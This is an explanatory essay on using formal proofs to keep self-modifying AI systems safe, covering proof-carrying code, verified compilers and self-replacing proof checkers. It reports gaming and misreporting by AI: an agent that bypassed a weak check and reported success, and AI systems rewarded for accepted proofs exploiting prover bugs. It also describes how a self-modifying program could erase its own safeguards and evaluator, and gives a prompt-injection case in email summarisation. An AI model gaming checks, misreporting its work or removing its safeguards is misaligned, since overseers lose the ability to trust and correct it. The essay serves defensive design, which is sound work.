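A specification can leave gaps for ordinary programs too, not only for agents that pursue a goal by unexpected means. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified compilers, illustrated this in 2026 with a company's email server. When an employee asks for his messages, the specification requires the server to return all of them, in any order. Any order is allowed because the fastest is often the one in which the messages are stored on disk.

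But a specification that allows "any order" also allows an order that depends on the boss's inbox. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the order of one reply could reveal 21 bits of somebody else's secrets and still satisfy the specification. Programmers call a specification nondeterministic when it allows several results for the same request. People tend to read this as meaning that they don't care which result they get, but a proof has to treat every allowed result as acceptable. A self-modifying server could therefore introduce the leak through an innocent speed improvement, with a valid proof that the new version still returns every message.

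The standard repair is a property called noninterference, which requires the server to give the employee the same reply in any two states that agree on everything he is allowed to know. This is a stronger kind of property than the ones in the spending example, because it compares two possible runs. Even a complete record of a single run cannot show a breach, because detecting one requires knowing what the reply would have been if the inbox upstairs had been different. Monitoring the live system therefore won't catch the leak, but a proof about the code can still rule it out.

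Even noninterference covers only what its author counts as part of the reply. In Chlipala's next example, the employee gets the same messages in the same order, but the server's response time depends on the boss's inbox and so reveals something about it. The author can require response times to match too. Even then, the server may write to memory on a different schedule, which a spy renting space on the same cloud machine might observe. Security researchers call these indirect routes side channels, and the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown made some of them usable in practice. Each repair covers only a channel that somebody has thought of. A complete list would depend on the physical machine, which the model in the proof describes only in part.

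### Choosing once from a menu

Forbidding all freedom would solve the email problem, but would also forbid most improvements. A compiler needs freedom more than most programs, because the same source has many correct translations into machine code and a better compiler finds a better one. Chlipala proposes a compromise in which people list acceptable deterministic behaviours, and the system picks one and keeps to it. He and his colleagues have used a similar approach to prove that compilers introduce no timing leaks. In that work, each run of the compiler settles on one deterministic behaviour, which may depend only on information that need not be secret.

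The two specifications differ formally in the order of two phrases. The loose specification is "for every request, there is an allowed order that the reply follows". The menu specification is "there is an allowed ordering rule that the reply follows for every request". The menu might contain sorting by date, by sender and by subject, all of which depend only on the employee's own messages. Once the server has picked "by date", it can no longer hide a secret in the order of the messages it returns.

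The choice of rule could still leak information. If the menu has eight rules and the server looks at the boss's inbox before choosing, the choice can leak three bits, so it must depend only on public information. In a self-modifying system, a thousand versions could leak 3,000 bits if each one could choose again, so the choice must pass unchanged from each version to the next, as `spent` does.

Chlipala suggests that the idea might extend to human values, with a menu of behaviours that all respect human rights but design the factories of the future differently. He presents this as a direction for research, and much of what makes the menu work for email seems to be missing. An ordering rule for email is safe because it may depend only on certain things, which a reader can check from its definition in a minute. Whether a plan for factories respects human rights depends on what it does to people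 in circumstances nobody has listed. To put a plan on the menu, somebody must already have a test for acceptable plans, which is what premise 1 requires.

Determinism does little to help here, since a fixed rule can reliably do harm. The number of available plans also matters. If one plan in a million has a hidden flaw, a random choice is fairly safe, but a system that searches for the highest score may choose the flawed plan, particularly if the flaw is what makes the score so high. A choice that binds forever also conflicts with authorised revision, so the owners would need a way to reopen it.

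The idea does carry over to values about what a decision may depend on, such as confidentiality and some kinds of impartiality. A rule that a lender must ignore an applicant's religion has the same logical form as the rule for the email server, although somebody would still have to decide how to treat postcodes that correlate with religion.

### Whether specifications become easier to write

In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, Chlipala argues that writing specifications will get easier as AI spreads. Finding out what users want has long been the slowest part of software engineering, because people struggle to explain it. A program, however, must have an unambiguous meaning for a computer to run it. If most requests for new software come from other programs, the new specification can often come directly from the requesting program's code or specification.

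Chlipala's example is a function `power(x, n)`, which raises x to the power n. An AI agent notices that half of its calls have n = 13 and writes `power13(x)`, which needs only five multiplications and no tests on n. Nobody has to ask users what `power13` should do, because its specification is that it equals `power(x, 13)` for every x. He expects that in large parts of the economy AI systems will deal only with each other, and that most software projects there will look like this one.

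This is plausible for `power13` and many similar components. But a derived specification also inherits its source's flaws. If fifty programs copy the clause that lets the email server use any order, all fifty may leak. Existing requirements are also often flawed. A reader with experience of very large corporate projects replied to Chlipala that their databases held thousands of requirements and were never fully consistent. A proof-based gate using such requirements would reject every change, because no program can satisfy two contradictory requirements.

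Chlipala points out that deep learning, the most popular kind of AI software, produces programs with little visible structure, so it is hard to tell what they are for. He would like people to design more systems to be understandable, and thinks there may be only a short time to choose such systems. He concedes that somebody must still write a specification for the AI ecosystem as a whole that makes its members develop in line with human goals and values, and that this remains at least as hard as before. Premise 1 depends on this specification, which the many easier specifications inside the ecosystem do not provide.

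## Proof-carrying code: changes that arrive with their own proof

Once somebody has written a property down, each change still needs a proof of it in a form that the checker can use. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, set out how proof-carrying code provides one. They had operating systems in mind. The kernel, which is the core of an operating system, can reach all of a computer's memory, and applications sometimes want to run a little of their own code inside it for speed. One bad instruction there can bring down the machine. The procedure has four steps:

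1. The receiver, here the kernel, publishes a policy that defines safe behaviour.
2. A generator turns the code and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The sender finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code.
4. The receiver generates the formula again from the code that arrived, checks that the attached proof proves exactly this formula, and runs the code without monitoring it.

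### A policy for packet filters

A packet filter is a short routine that looks at each packet arriving from the network and decides whether some application wants it. It may read the packet, use 16 bytes of scratch memory, and touch nothing else. When the kernel calls the filter, register r1 holds the address of the packet, r2 holds the packet's length, and r3 holds the address of the scratch memory. The processor handles eight bytes at a time, so let rd(a) mean that the eight bytes at address a are safe to read, and wr(a) that they are safe to read or write. Apart from some clauses about valid register values, the kernel guarantees this precondition:

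```
64 ≤ r2 < 2^32
for all i:     0 ≤ i < r2 and 8 divides i     ⇒  rd(r1 + i)
for all j:     0 ≤ j < 16 and 8 divides j     ⇒  wr(r3 + j)
for all i, j:  0 ≤ i < r2 and 0 ≤ j < 16      ⇒  r1 + i ≠ r3 + j
```

The number 64 is the minimum length of an Ethernet packet, and the last line means that the packet and the scratch memory do not overlap.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program, as in the proof about the division loop. A load from address a adds rd(a) to the formula, and a store adds wr(a). A branch adds one implication for each way it can go. In the finished formula, the precondition implies everything the generator has collected, for all register values and all memory contents.

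Suppose a filter loads the eight bytes at offset 8, compares two of them with the code for the Internet Protocol (IP), and returns yes or no. Its formula reduces to "the precondition implies rd(r1 + 8)". The proof sets i = 8 in the second line. This works because 8 is divisible by 8 and is less than r2, since r2 is at least 64. A filter that loads the bytes at offset 64 has no such proof, because a packet of exactly 64 bytes ends at offset 63. If the filter first compares r2 with 64 and skips the load when the packet is too short, the proof can use the fact that 64 < r2 wherever the load happens.

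To justify running the code unmonitored, Necula and Lee describe an imaginary version of their processor, the DEC Alpha, that tests rd or wr before every memory access and gets stuck if the test fails. They prove that code whose formula has been proved never gets stuck. The real Alpha makes no such tests, but it runs such code in the same way, because none of the tests would fail.

They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and ran them on 200,000 packets recorded at Carnegie Mellon University:

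| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

An Alpha instruction takes four bytes, so the first filter's eight instructions take up only 32 of its 385 bytes. Most of the rest is the proof and a table for decoding it. The checker was about five pages of C, and the prover found each proof in five to ten seconds when it could run without help.

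The usual alternative at the time was the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each filter and tests its memory accesses as it runs. It was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts tests into the machine code. For the TCP filter, the running time saved exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the roughly 1,000 packets a second on that network, this took about one second and half a minute, respectively.

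None of the four filters has a loop. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that does, and they had to write its loop invariant by hand because their prover could not find one. They considered finding loop invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. The receiver does not have to find the invariant, because it arrives with the code. Checking the whole proof took 3.6 milliseconds.

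Suppose somebody alters the file on its way to the kernel. If they change the code, the kernel will very probably generate a different formula, which the old proof does not prove. If they change the proof, it either breaks a rule of the logic or proves some other formula. The altered file passes the check only if it contains a valid proof for its code, which means the code still obeys the policy.

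Such tampering is harmless only in the sense that the code still obeys the policy. An attacker could change the number that the IP filter compares against, so that the application receives the wrong packets. The filter would still read only the memory it is allowed to read, and this would be just as easy to prove. The policy also allows slightly more than Necula and Lee's informal summary, which restricts reads to the packet and the scratch memory. With a 65-byte packet, i can be 64, and a load at that offset fetches bytes 64 to 71, seven of which lie beyond the packet. This does no damage if the kernel stores packets in whole eight-byte units, but the proof does not establish that it does.

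### What the receiver still has to trust

The receiver can reliably check code from an untrusted sender only if its own tools are correct. If the verification-condition generator's rule for stores left out wr(a), the requirement that address a be writable, a filter that overwrites the kernel could arrive with a valid proof. Generators for full programming languages are large programs, so such mistakes are a real possibility.

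In 2001, Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, proposed a remedy called foundational proof-carrying code. The receiver keeps only a checker for a general-purpose logic, a description in that logic of what each machine instruction does, and a definition of safety. The sender must prove from these alone that the code is safe. Senders may still use shortcuts such as the rule for stores, but they must first prove each one as a theorem about the machine. Nobody could prove the faulty rule, so the mistake would be found before it did any harm. Proving the shortcuts takes a lot of work, but it only has to be done once for each machine.

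Linux's eBPF, an extended form of BPF, does not require a proof from the sender. Instead, the kernel analyses the code itself. Flaws in that analysis have allowed malicious programs to read and write arbitrary kernel memory.

Few programmers write machine code by hand, so most proofs begin as proofs about source code. A faulty compiler can then produce machine code that lacks the proven property. Chlipala (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, describes two ways to address this problem. A certified compiler, such as CompCert for the language C, comes with a proof about the compiler itself, which covers every program it translates. A certifying compiler translates the proof along with the code, so that each output has its own proof.

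The difference between verified and certifying compilers matters when the receiver distrusts the sender. CompCert's theorem does not cover a binary that someone only claims to have compiled with CompCert, so the receiver would have to compile the source itself. With a certifying compiler, the receiver can check the proof that comes with the output, whoever sent it. A bug in the compiler leads to a proof that fails the check, so the receiver misses an update but does not accept a bad one. This suits a system that also rewrites its own tools, since nothing about the compiler has to be proved again when it changes. Compilers that compile their own next versions already rewrite their own tools in a limited way, and *Safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* recommends using them to study safe self-improvement.

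### When one system is both sender and receiver

In the spending agent, the part that writes patches is the sender and the update rule U is the receiver. The policy is the set of three conditions that U enforces on a patched version, and the precondition is the invariant on `spent` and `left`. The kernel guaranteed the precondition for its filters, but here the outgoing version must guarantee it at the handover.

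Hardware keeps an ordinary application out of the kernel's memory, but the patch writer may share memory with U. If the patch writer can swap the patch after the check, or edit the policy beforehand, the proof is worthless. U should therefore copy the patch to memory that the writer cannot access, then check and install that copy.

A kernel's designers write its safety policy to protect it from untrusted code, but an agent that wrote its own policy could make it as lax as it liked. Necula and Lee suggested that a sender might propose a new policy, which the receiver would accept if it implied some basic notion of safety. An agent could likewise propose a new policy, which would be accepted if it implied the owners' original one, as in the stricter-only rule for U.

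### Skills and plans from strangers

Chlipala imagines AI agents that trade skills as code modules, which the buyer copies in without having to learn anything. A digital signature would identify the seller, but the seller could still sign a faulty module by mistake or a malicious one on purpose. In the event-stream incident, a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that took effect only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. Checking signatures would not have caught this, because the maintainer's signature would have been genuine.

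The buyer wants to know that its invariants will still hold, but the seller knows nothing about the buyer's internals. An isolation policy avoids this problem. Suppose the spending agent buys a module that compares prices, under a policy that it writes only to its own memory and never calls the payment function. The module then cannot change `spent` or `left`, so the agent's proof about the cap holds for any module that meets the policy. Memory safety is one such policy, and Chlipala notes that most early work on proof-carrying code dealt with it. Type systems in languages such as Rust check it almost automatically.

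Even so, the module could steer every purchase to the seller's own shop. To rule that out, the buyer would need functional correctness, which means specifying exactly what the module must compute. Chlipala says this style often takes the most work. If the buyer also wants to stop the module from leaking secrets through its timing, the policy has to cover side channels.

Erik Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), applies the method to a single plan. An agent that summarises emails might read a message telling it to send the whole inbox to a stranger. Meijer makes the agent write out its plan before it reads any email, and the plan runs only after a verifier has shown that it obeys the policy. The policy might, for example, forbid sending email content to an address outside the company. In the article, existing analysis tools do much of the checking. In the talk *I've never seen anything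 scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026), he has agents submit machine-checkable safety proofs with their plans.

Meijer also shows how a policy can be too weak. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires only that both files be gone at the end. The agent can satisfy it by deleting every text file. Meijer adds a frame condition to the deletion tool, requiring that files not matching the given pattern stay unchanged. But deleting everything that matches `*.txt` still satisfies the task specification, which must also require that all files other than the two named ones stay.

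### The cost of a broader policy

A recent proof about a whole kernel gives an idea of the effort needed to prove a broad policy. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written without verification in mind. They proved that if the user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce on the console is `hello world` or one of the listed errors, for every interleaving of eight processor cores and after any power failure. The theorem also covers several other commands and implies that users cannot corrupt the kernel.

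The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, though the total also covers some user programs. AI agents wrote most of the proof, and the work took 102 days, including building the framework. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. In the spirit of Appel's proposal, the theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel running on a formal model of the processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

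This theorem covers only a safety property, so a system that printed nothing at all would satisfy it. It also does not include noninterference, so one process might still leak data to another. A self-modifying system would have to redo part of the proof work after each change, depending on how much of the old proof still applies.

### How well AI systems write verified code

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand more than to any limitation of the theory. Language models have greatly reduced this effort. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof, usually allowing five attempts. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in the language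 Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. In Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to work out more of the steps itself.

On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that needed only proofs, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. But most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and some were easier than they looked. In a sample of the solved tasks, Bursuc and colleagues found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. The sets of tasks also differed between languages. *AlgoVeri* poses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny.

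*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. One specification, for example, requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. An agent passes only if it proves every specification in a project, and a strict gate would apply the same standard. The best agent passed on 27 projects when it wrote both the code and the proofs, and every agent failed on the same ten projects. On the harder projects, agents often rewrote part of the code and broke proofs elsewhere in the project. This is a serious weakness for self-modification, because every update rewrites code.

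Vero also accepts a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, and such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A gate that accepted them could alert its owners when their requirements contradict each other.

Some larger verified programs now exist outside benchmarks. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for every compression level and any input under a gigabyte. According to kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers*, ten agents did this autonomously. The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that copies its input unchanged, but the converted library also passed zlib's test suite. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors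 in the application code but did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that the cost of such assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40 for security software that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK. Several defects still got through. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a transposed key derivation satisfied every formula the prover had to check. In another case, the agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

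People also still do much of the planning. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager". For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework themselves and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. An agent that updated itself without supervision would have to do this planning too.

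## The proof checker and what protects it

A proof from an AI system is only as reliable as the checker that accepts it. Under premise 4, the checker accepts proofs only of statements that are true in the model, and it stays intact. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) break the first of these conditions into three claims: the rules of the logic lead only to true statements, the checker's source code follows those rules, and the runtime (the software that carries out a program's instructions on a particular kind of computer) executes that code correctly.

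### A small kernel and what lies beneath it

Most proof assistants make the second claim easier to believe by keeping the critical code small. Robin Milner and his colleagues developed the standard way to do this in the early 1970s for a program called LCF, and provers of the HOL family, such as HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle, still use it. A theorem is a value of a special type, `thm`, just as 7 is a value of the type "whole number". Only a few functions, called the kernel, can create a `thm`, and each applies one rule of the logic. For example, one might take the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and return the theorem "B". The rest of the prover can be huge and full of mistakes, because it can get a theorem only by calling the kernel, so a mistake leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light has about 400 lines.

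In this design a proof is usually a program that calls the kernel. A gate that checks such a proof runs the sender's code alongside the kernel and relies on the programming language to keep the two apart. HOL Light is written in OCaml, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) mentions two OCaml features that undermined this separation. Object magic could defeat the type system, and programs could change text strings after creating them, so a user could edit a theorem to state something other than what the kernel had proved. Researchers closed both gaps with a version of the kernel in CakeML, a language with a formally specified meaning. Alternatively, the sender can write out every proof step as data, which the receiver reads but never runs. This is safer, but the files can run to gigabytes.

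Whichever form the proof takes, a gate's trusted base contains more than the kernel:

- the logic, and any axioms that somebody has added to it;
- the compiler and runtime that execute the kernel;
- the operating system and the hardware;
- the code that reads proofs in and reports the results;
- the definitions in the statement being proved, including the specification and the model of the machine.

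The runtime alone is far larger than the kernel. Davis and Myreen put the source code of typical OCaml and Common Lisp systems at 15 to 50 megabytes, while LCF-style provers have at most a few thousand lines that matter for soundness.

A bad definition can also make a sound logic inconsistent. Suppose a proof begins by defining a function f with f(x) = 1 + f(x). Then f(0) = 1 + f(0), but no number equals itself plus one, so the logic now contains a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including "this patch obeys the cap". Milawa, the prover that Davis and Myreen studied, excludes f because it accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function always terminates.

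A soundness bug is a fault that lets a prover accept a false statement. Davis and Myreen report that ACL2, PVS and similar tools, which depend mainly on review and testing, are usually reliable but have sometimes had such bugs. They consider this tolerable in practice because a prover with a few esoteric bugs is probably still better than human proof checking. This is reasonable if the users want true theorems. A mathematician has no reason to edit the strings inside a theorem, but an AI system whose training rewards accepted proofs may try anything that gets a proof accepted, and an obscure bug then does as much harm as an obvious one.

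In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson pointed out that a compiler can insert a fault into the programs it translates and into every new copy of itself, even when the source code of the programs and the compiler is clean. In a system that rebuilds its own tools, such a fault would persist through each rebuild. Neither reading the source nor proving a theorem about it can rule out the fault. A proof about the compiled bytes can, because the theorem would be false if the bytes contained the fault.

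### Milawa replaces its own checker

Davis built Milawa for his doctoral thesis. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp, and the first 800 are a plain proof checker, here called L1. Proofs for L1 spell out every use of a primitive rule, which makes them too long for serious work. The kernel therefore has a command, `switch`, that replaces the current checker with a new one, N, which the user has written. The command succeeds only if the user has already proved a formula called the fidelity claim, using the checker in force at the time. Roughly, it is:

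```
for every x:  if N accepts x as a proof,
              then there is some p that L1 accepts as a proof
              and that has the same conclusion as x
```

Suppose N has an extra rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A" in one step. L1 needs two steps for this. The first introduces "not A or A", which L1 accepts for any A. The second uses the cut rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". With A in place of C, the result is "B or A". To justify the new rule, Davis wrote a function that builds these two steps for any A and B, and proved that L1 accepts whatever the function builds. N never has to run the function, because knowing that the two-step proof exists is enough.

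Milawa makes ten switches, from Level 1, which is L1, to Level 11. The switch to Level 2 adds 26 rules of the kind just described, and the proof of its fidelity claim involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. At Level 11 a single proof step can apply a whole sequence of the prover's search methods. Davis and Myreen built the same moderately difficult proof for each level, measuring its size in conses, the two-part cells that make up Lisp data:

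| Level | What the level adds | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primitive rules only | not completed (over 25 GB) | – |
| 2 | rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | assumptions used in rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
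| 7 | splitting and tidying in one step | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | rewriting with its main steps recorded | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | unconditional rewriting, no record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | conditional rewriting, no record | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

Checking took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. A self-modifying system that had to keep its first checker might be able to prove very little in the time available.

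The fidelity claim resembles the stricter-only condition on the spending agent's update rule U, under which a later rule may accept nothing that U would reject. Applied to individual proofs, that condition would rule out every useful switch in Milawa, because Level 2 exists to accept short proofs that L1 rejects. Milawa compares conclusions instead. For the spending agent, a later rule could then accept a short proof about a patch as long as some longer proof of the same fact would have satisfied U. Every fidelity claim refers back to L1 rather than to the level just before, so small departures can't add up over ten switches. A checker that accepts no proofs would also satisfy the fidelity claim, so it would be safe to install, though useless.

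No level has to prove its own logic sound, which Löb's theorem would prevent. Davis and Myreen proved the logic sound from outside, in HOL4. A fidelity claim is about N as a mathematical function, but after the switch the computer runs a compiled version of N. If the compiler made a mistake, the running checker could accept invalid proofs even though the claim was true. Davis and Myreen therefore wrote a new Lisp runtime, Jitawa, which compiles functions to machine code as it runs, and verified its 8,200 lines of machine code in HOL4.

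The final theorem about Milawa covers its logic, kernel and runtime together. When Milawa's kernel runs on Jitawa, it proves only statements that are true in Milawa's logic, however anyone uses `switch`, so it can never prove "true equals false". User-defined functions also cannot print a line that falsely looks like a theorem announcement, which matters because a gate acts on what the checker prints.

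The theorem relies on a model of the processor that covers about fifty kinds of instruction. Davis and Myreen trust this model because they tested it against real hardware, though they tested the 64-bit version less than the older 32-bit one. The small C program that allocates memory and starts Jitawa is unverified, as are the standard routines that read input and write output. The theorem also allows Jitawa to stop with an error message, for example when it runs out of memory, so it doesn't guarantee that a valid proof will be accepted. Running all ten switches on Jitawa takes five days, about eight times as long as on a good ordinary Lisp system.

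### Provers that verify themselves

Anyone who relies on Milawa's theorem also relies on HOL4, which checked it. Verifying HOL4 would not remove the need for trust, as *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains. People would still have to trust the prover that verified it, even if that prover were HOL4 itself, because somebody might use a bug in a prover to prove that the same prover has no bugs.

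John Harrison verified HOL Light's kernel in HOL Light in 2006. *Metamath Zero* (2019) calls this the earliest known case of a prover verifying its own implementation, but notes that the proof concerned a translation of the kernel into logic, and that nobody had verified the translation or OCaml itself. A proof like this protects well against accidental bugs, because to escape detection a bug would have to lie exactly where the proof depended on it. It protects much less well against a bug that someone has planted, or that a search has found and learned to exploit.

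CakeML, the language behind the repaired HOL Light kernel, has a verified compiler that can compile itself. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function inside HOL4 and proved it correct there. Compiling it with an ordinary compiler would have brought back Thompson's problem, so they first had HOL4 itself translate CakeML into machine code, as the memoir *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948 -- 22 August 2017* (2018) describes. This gave them a running compiler with a proof that it generates correct machine code. A hidden fault could still affect the result through the ML system that runs HOL4, but it would have to corrupt a proof without causing any step to fail, which is much harder than adding a few instructions to a program.

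Candle is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML and includes the CakeML compiler. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) report in *Candle* that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. The sender of a proof can therefore submit a program, as in other LCF-style systems, and a proof covers the whole compiled system. But the guarantee covers only what appears on a special output channel that the kernel controls, as CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains. By default, this channel prints to standard output, where a user's own program normally prints too. A gate that treated every line there as a theorem might act on text that the sender had printed, so it should send the kernel's channel somewhere else. This requires editing a C file, which then needs careful review.

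### A compiler compiled by itself, again and again

For compilers that compile their own next versions, Chlipala gives an argument by induction. Call a compiler correct if the code it produces for any program behaves as that program does. Let s be the source code of a compiler, and suppose that somebody has proved that any program behaving as s describes is a correct compiler. Start from a correct executable compiler c₁, and produce each later version by running the current one on s:

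```
cₙ₊₁ = cₙ(s)
```

If cₙ is correct, then cₙ₊₁ behaves as s describes, so cₙ₊₁ is also a correct compiler. By induction, every later version is correct. The compiler's theorem covers all programs, including the compiler itself, so no step needs a new proof. If people improve the source code, they have to prove that the new source also describes a correct compiler.

This loop soon stops improving if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Both c₂ and c₃ behave as s describes, so they turn s into the same code, and c₄ is byte-for-byte identical to c₃. To get further improvement, either somebody must change s, or the compiler must be free to choose among many correct translations. In the second case, a faster compiler could search more translations in the same time and find a better one.

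The challenge problem that Chlipala set in 2026 includes such a search. He asks for a compiler that meets three requirements:

1. It can compile itself.
2. It uses large-scale parallel computation, of the kind familiar from deep learning, to make better decisions.
3. It has a formal proof that it meets its functional requirements and any others that turn out to matter, such as those on timing.

CompCert fails the first requirement because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's own language, while CakeML satisfies it. Chlipala says that verified compilers have so far done rather little searching and hardly used parallelism. Letting a compiler choose freely among translations also brings back the problem of the email server, since the choice could depend on somebody's secrets.

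The problem is a good test case because people already agree on what a correct compiler is, and compilers have helped build their own successors for decades. The induction is harder to transfer to an agent because it relies on each new version behaving as some fixed source code describes, and requiring an agent's successors to preserve its behaviour leaves them no room to make better decisions.

### Where the checker should sit

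So far the checker has shared a computer, and often memory, with the code it judges. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that this leaves the checker unprotected in principle. In the paper's model, a program holds a description of itself from which it can reconstruct its entire source code. At each step, the program simulates itself for a limited time, an evaluator judges the simulation, and a modifier outputs the source code of the successor, which then runs. All of these parts belong to the source code that the program can rewrite.

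Zhang and colleagues prove that any self-modifying program of the kind they study can reach any source code in a finite series of steps. It can even replace the core that carries out the changes, in three steps: it stores a new core as inactive data, redirects execution to it, and then overwrites the old core. The program can therefore erase any safeguard in its source code. An evaluator that vetoes such changes doesn't prevent this, because the program can rewrite the evaluator too. They conclude that a safeguard is unconditional only if something outside the program enforces it, in a place where the program has no write access.

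This result is compatible with the induction for U, which sits inside every version of the spending agent and yet survives every change, because the proof in this preprint uses an evaluator that accepts everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter evaluator limits which steps a system actually takes, though not which source codes it could reach in principle. U rejects any patch that would remove U, so the agent never takes that step. The result still matters in practice because it shows that only U's own correct operation protects it.

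The alternative is to put the checker out of the system's reach. It could run on a separate computer, the only one able to write to the agent's program storage. The agent would send a patch with a proof, and the checker would install or refuse it. Even a badly faulty version of the agent could not then alter the checker, the policy or the owners' key. Zhang and colleagues call human and institutional oversight the only natural boundary at present, but they also allow for boundaries in hardware or in an external runtime. The kernel that checked Necula and Lee's packet filters was already a boundary of this kind, since no application could write to its memory.

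Even when the checker is kept separate from the agent, it still has to read files that the agent has written, and a bug in the code that reads them could let a malformed file take control of the checker. Jitawa's design keeps this risk small by taking all input from one stream and sending all output to another. The agent could also change its behaviour without changing its program if an approved version contains an interpreter that follows instructions stored as data. Either the proof for that version must cover every set of instructions the agent might store, or the checker must treat those instructions as code and require a proof whenever they change.

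A checker that nobody can change also keeps its faults forever. Milawa's method does not help, because a fidelity claim only compares a new checker with L1. If L1 accepted a false statement, a new checker that also accepted it would still count as faithful, so the fault could persist through all ten switches.

The logic stays fixed as well. Anything Level 11 accepts has a proof in L1, even if that proof is too long for any computer to hold, so the later levels are faster but can't prove anything new. As with U, if a good patch needs an axiom the logic lacks, somebody outside the system has to judge that the axiom is true and add it.

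Owners who want to correct faults must therefore be able to replace the checker themselves. This carries the same risks of theft and persuasion as signed changes to the goal. It also doesn't undo the changes that the faulty checker has already approved. If the owners have kept every patch and its proof, they can run all the proofs through the repaired checker. They can no longer rely on the versions from the first failed proof onward. The patch with the failed proof may be harmless, but it and every later patch need a new proof.

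A second, independently written checker might catch a fault in the first before it does damage. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle can record their steps in a shared format so that one prover can check another's work. In 2015 Davis and Myreen found that these methods struggled with proofs of tens of thousands of lines, and the recent proof about the xv6 kernel is many times longer. Where the method is practical, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each checker to be accepted. Both checkers would still use the same policy and machine model, so neither would catch a mistake in those.

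## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor's reasoning

Davis and Myreen had to prove Milawa's logic sound inside a different prover, because no consistent theory that contains arithmetic can prove its own soundness. The same limit affects a self-modifying system if the current version has to prove that its successor, which will itself act on proofs, will act well.

Suppose the spending agent's next version will sign contracts with options, penalties and renewals, but only after proving that signing them cannot push total spending above 100. Nobody has drafted these contracts yet, so the current version cannot examine them. It must instead argue that its successor signs only contracts it has proved safe, and that those contracts are therefore safe. An agent that reasons in the same logic as its successor cannot make this inference from "proved safe" to "safe", even though it looks trivial.

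### Provability as a statement about numbers

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that contains the arithmetic of whole numbers. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA). In work published in 1931, Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it has a code number too, and checking a proof becomes a calculation with numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes Proof(p, x) for the arithmetical formula that is true exactly when p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x. "T proves A" then becomes a statement about numbers:

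```
□A   =   there is a number p such that Proof(p, code of A)
```

Since □A is a sentence in the language of T, T can prove statements about what T proves. If T proves A, some p encodes a proof of A, and T can prove □A by checking that p. If T does not prove A, □A is false, but no finite number of checks can establish this, because there is always another p to try.

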